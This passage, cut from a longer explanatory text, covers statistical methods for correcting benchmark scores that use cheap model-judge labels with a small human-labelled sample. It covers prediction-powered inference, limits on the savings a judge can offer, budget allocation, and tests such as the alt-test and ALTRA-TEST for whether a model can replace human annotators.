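or 3.1 points. Reaching it with gold labels alone would take about 640 of them, so the 20,000 silver labels have done the work of 240 gold ones. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the gold subsample. Another million silver labels would reduce the margin only from 3.1 to 3.0 points.

Survey statisticians have long used the same calculation, which they call the "difference estimator". In an outside check, *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that the method's confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should, while treating predictions as real data gave invalid results.

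Inverting the label noise formula would also correct the score from 74 to 80, but only if the labeller's mistakes are independent of the tested model's. Prediction-powered inference doesn't need that assumption because it measures the difference between silver and gold scores directly. The builder must measure this difference separately for each model, because the same silver labels would lower the score of a model that is right 95 percent of the time by 9 points instead of 6. If the items have fixed answers, one set of gold labels is enough for every model, but if the responses are open-ended, people have to judge each model's output.

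Errors in the gold labels carry over directly into the corrected estimate. If each gold label comes from one annotator who is right 90 percent of the time, the estimate returns to 74. A majority vote of three such annotators would bring it to 78.3. Using several annotators per item is therefore more important for a gold subsample than for a test that only ranks models.

### When the correction makes things worse

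The basic method can give a wider margin than gold labels alone, because it adds the silver labels' errors to the calculation. A tuned version avoids this by giving the silver scores a weight, λ:

estimate = average gold score + λ × (average silver score on all items − average silver score on the subsample)

If the model's silver score is lower on the whole set than on the subsample, the subsample was probably a little too easy, and the formula lowers the estimate. A weight of 1 gives the basic method and a weight of 0 ignores the silver labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the best weight as

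λ = Cov(gold, silver) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(silver))

where the covariance measures how strongly the two scores rise and fall together. In the example, λ is 0.65 and the margin falls to 2.7 points, as if there were about 840 gold labels.

The benefit shrinks as the tested model improves. This table applies both versions to 400 gold and 20,000 silver labels, again with 10 percent of the silver labels wrong at random:

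| True accuracy of the tested model | Gold labels needed for the same precision as the basic method | Gold labels needed for the same precision as the tuned method |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 820 | 970 |
| 80% | 640 | 840 |
| 90% | 370 | 650 |
| 95% | 200 | 530 |

For the 95 percent model, the basic correction has the same effect as discarding half of the gold labels. The tuned version still helps, but 20,000 silver labels now add only as much as 130 more gold labels would.

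### How little a weaker judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove a general limit on how much silver scores from a model judge can add to gold labels. If the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, no unbiased method can give more precision than doubling the number of gold labels would. A builder with 400 gold labels can then get at most the precision of 800, however many silver labels the judge produces.

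If the tested model and the judge are each right 90 percent of the time, 100 out of 1,000 answers are wrong, and the judge correctly marks 90 of those as wrong. It also marks 90 of the 900 right answers as wrong. Half of the 180 apparent failures are therefore the judge's mistakes, and only people can tell which ones.

In mathematical terms, the gold labels are worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times their number, where ρ is the correlation between gold and silver scores. The proof shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the stated condition. In the case just described it is 0.39, which gives a factor of 1.64. The model with 80 percent accuracy can exceed the limit slightly, with a factor of 2.14, because it makes twice as many mistakes as the judge. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the tested model's mistakes, the limit is 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could in principle save a factor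 of four.

High agreement does not guarantee any saving. A judge that approves every answer from a very accurate model will have high agreement but adds no information, just as a validator that accepts every BLiMP pair adds none.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on real data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the savings factor stayed below two, often far below, unless a leading model of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge sometimes came close to two but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes or no increased the savings slightly.

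These models are old, but better judges don't remove the limit if the tested models improve too, because it depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the tested model. The limit may not apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. It also assumes that every item has the same chance of getting a gold label.

Without correction, a judge can rank models better than itself in reverse order. Suppose several models correctly answer every question the judge gets right, and also some that the judge gets wrong. Each additional right answer conflicts with the judge's label and is marked wrong, so the best model scores lowest. When Llama 3 70B, which scores 79 percent on MMLU, supplied the labels for the ten leading models of mid-2024, their ranking changed considerably.

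### Choosing the split

The 20,000 silver labels in the example cost money. The machine verdicts on a SynthAVE item cost about a two-hundredth as much as three human answers to a CondaQA question. On the more cautious assumption that a silver label costs a hundredth as much as a gold one, the builder has spent the price of 600 gold labels.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the share of silver items that should also get a gold label under the basic method:

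share = √( (cost of silver / cost of gold) × D / (V − D) )

V is the variance of the gold scores, and D is the average squared difference between gold and silver scores. For right-or-wrong scores, D is how often the two differ. In the example, the share is √(0.01 × 0.10 / 0.06), or about 13 percent, but the builder had gold labels for only 2 percent.

| What the price of 600 gold labels buys | Estimate centres on | Margin, basic method | Margin, tuned method |
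|---|---|---|---|
| 600 gold | 80 | 3.2 | |
| 557 gold, 4,313 silver | 80 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 400 gold, 20,000 silver | 80 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 60,000 silver | 74 | 0.4 | |

With the basic method, the original split is hardly better than spending the whole budget on gold labels. The better split still spends 93 percent on them.

According to the formula, the basic method does best with gold labels alone when D is nearly as large as V or larger. This happens for a model with 90 percent accuracy, because V is then 0.09 and D is still 0.10. The tuned version could still gain something from silver labels, but a builder who plans to test much better models later should put more of the budget into gold.

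*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) gives a rule for checking an existing split: the share of the variance that comes from the correction should equal the share of the budget spent on expensive labels. In its experiments, the cheap scores came from GPT-4.1 nano and the expensive labels from GPT-5 rather than people. With expensive labels on 50 of 1,000 prompts, the correction contributed about 90 percent of the uncertainty, but these labels took less than half of the budget, so buying more of them would have made the scores more precise. This split still ranked systems with 94 percent accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using GPT-5 throughout, so a builder who only needs a ranking may reasonably buy fewer expensive labels than the rule suggests.

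### Sending the doubtful items to people

A builder can also give gold labels more often to items whose silver labels are likely to be wrong. In Angelopoulos and Eisenstein's version, an item's chance of getting a gold label is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on it, and the most doubtful items always get one. The estimate divides each difference between the gold and silver labels by that chance. If an item had a 1 in 20 chance, its difference counts 20 times, because it also represents about 19 similar items that nobody checked.

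SynthAVE's labels would suit this method, since its auditor found errors only where the machine judges disagreed. But the builder still has to give unanimous items some chance of being checked. Otherwise, the correction would not account for any mistakes that all the judges made.

The gain depends on knowing in advance where the judge is unreliable. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues warn that early estimates of this are poor, and that language models' own uncertainty estimates are imperfect. Starting with a small random pilot is safer.

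Several papers from 2026 refine other parts of the method:

- *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) also takes into account that some comparisons cost more than others. It gives the judge's verdict to a second model as one piece of evidence among several, so that this model can learn to ignore a poor judge.
- *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately, which matters if it approves bad answers more often than it rejects good ones.
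- *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) divides the money among several judges, since a small specialised one may be more reliable on some items than an expensive general one.

The last method reduces the random variation in the judges' scores. It can't replace gold labels if all the judges lean the same way.

### The gold sample must come from the silver set

All these corrections assume that the gold items are a random sample of the silver items, or that the builder knows each item's chance of selection. Under either condition, the difference between gold and silver scores on the sample also applies, within its margin of error, to the unchecked items.

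SEAHateCheck's template cases can't correct its silver set of generated sentences. If a detector scores 74 on the templates and 70 on the generated cases, adding the 4-point difference to the silver score only reproduces the template score. Part of the gap may come from wrong labels and part from different sentences, and no calculation can separate the two without gold labels on generated cases. The 400 silver cases that annotators checked could supply these labels, if the team drew them at random. With 100 cases per language, the margin of error for a model that scores 80 percent in Indonesian would be 6 to 8 points.

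Some less obvious choices also break the condition:

- **Choosing gold items by hand.** CroissantMiner's team did this with its gold papers.
- **Dropping disputed items.** If annotators label a random sample and the builder keeps only the unanimous items, the sample no longer represents the silver set. For the correction, every sampled item needs a label, for example by majority vote.
- **Using the gold items to improve the labeller.** If the builder rewrites the labeller's prompt until it does well on the gold subsample, its errors there will be rarer than elsewhere. Angelopoulos and colleagues require a labeller that is independent of the gold data.

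Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some cases in which the two sets differ, but only with further assumptions about how they differ. A template and a freely written post differ in too many unknown ways for this extension to help.

Even a correct estimate applies only to the kind of item in the silver set. If the generated questions are easier than human ones, as they were for DROP, accurate gold labels will give a more precise score on easy questions.

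### Testing whether a model can replace an annotator

Some builders want to know whether a model is good enough to use without correction. Agreement figures alone don't settle this, because human annotators also disagree with each other, and it is unclear what level of agreement to demand.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes comparing the model with individual annotators. The alt-test needs at least three annotators who label the same 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether that person or the model agrees better with the rest.

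Suppose that on 100 items the model does at least as well as the first annotator on 92, and the annotator does at least as well as the model on 93, so the model is one point behind. Because the model is much cheaper, the builder accepts a small disadvantage, say 10 points, and uses a statistical test to check whether the true disadvantage is below that. Here it very probably is (p ≈ 0.01), so the model wins against this annotator. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators after an adjustment for running several tests. On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with some prompt.

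The alt-test doesn't work when different people label different items, as crowd workers usually do. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their test, also written AltRA-Test, works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, allowing repeats, and three human labels for each.
2. Replace one of the three labels with the model's.
3. Calculate the agreement among the three people and in the mixed panel, using Krippendorff's alpha.
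4. Repeat many times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the samples, the mixed panel's disagreement is less than 10 percent higher than the human panel's.

If agreement among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40. The mixed panel's disagreement may be as high as 0.44, so its agreement must stay above 0.56.

In simulations with 200 items, the test accepted 98 percent of models that were more accurate than the human annotators and fewer than 5 percent of those that were less accurate. With 100 items, it accepted 88 percent of the better models. It also accepted more of the better models than the alt-test did at the same rate of false acceptance.

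Omar and colleagues then tried 18 models on 20 real datasets. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Every model passed on one set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where agreement among people was 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached 0.61. Because results varied so much by task, a builder can't rely on a result from someone else's task.

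One image dataset, CIFAR-10H, has known correct labels. On that dataset, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

### When people hardly agree

The test becomes too lenient when human agreement is very low, because the permitted loss grows with disagreement. Consider a model that labels at random. Replacing one of three annotators with it leaves only one human pair out of three pairs, so agreement falls to about a third:

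| Human agreement | Lowest agreement allowed for the mixed panel | Agreement with a random labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.02 |

In the last row, the random labeller passes the test. By this rough calculation, that starts to happen when human agreement falls to about 0.13. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that random models began to pass when agreement was below 0.1, and they recommend using the test only when it is at least 0.2. GPT-HateCheck's crowd workers were far below 0.2 when they judged whether messages fitted their function, so passing the test on their labels would have meant almost nothing.

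Agreement can also be low because groups hold different views. On DICES, where human agreement was about 0.20, four models passed when the test drew annotators from the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed. The other three failed among Latinx annotators.

No version of the test can detect mistakes that the model shares with the people it replaces. Passing also means only that the model is about as good as one typical annotator, which is a lower standard than gold. If each annotator is right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right about 90 percent of the time, so silver labels from a model that matches one annotator would have about twice as many errors as the majority's labels. The builder would still need a sample of gold labels to correct the scores, but the 100 or so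 items collected for the test can be the start of that sample if they are drawn at random from the silver set.
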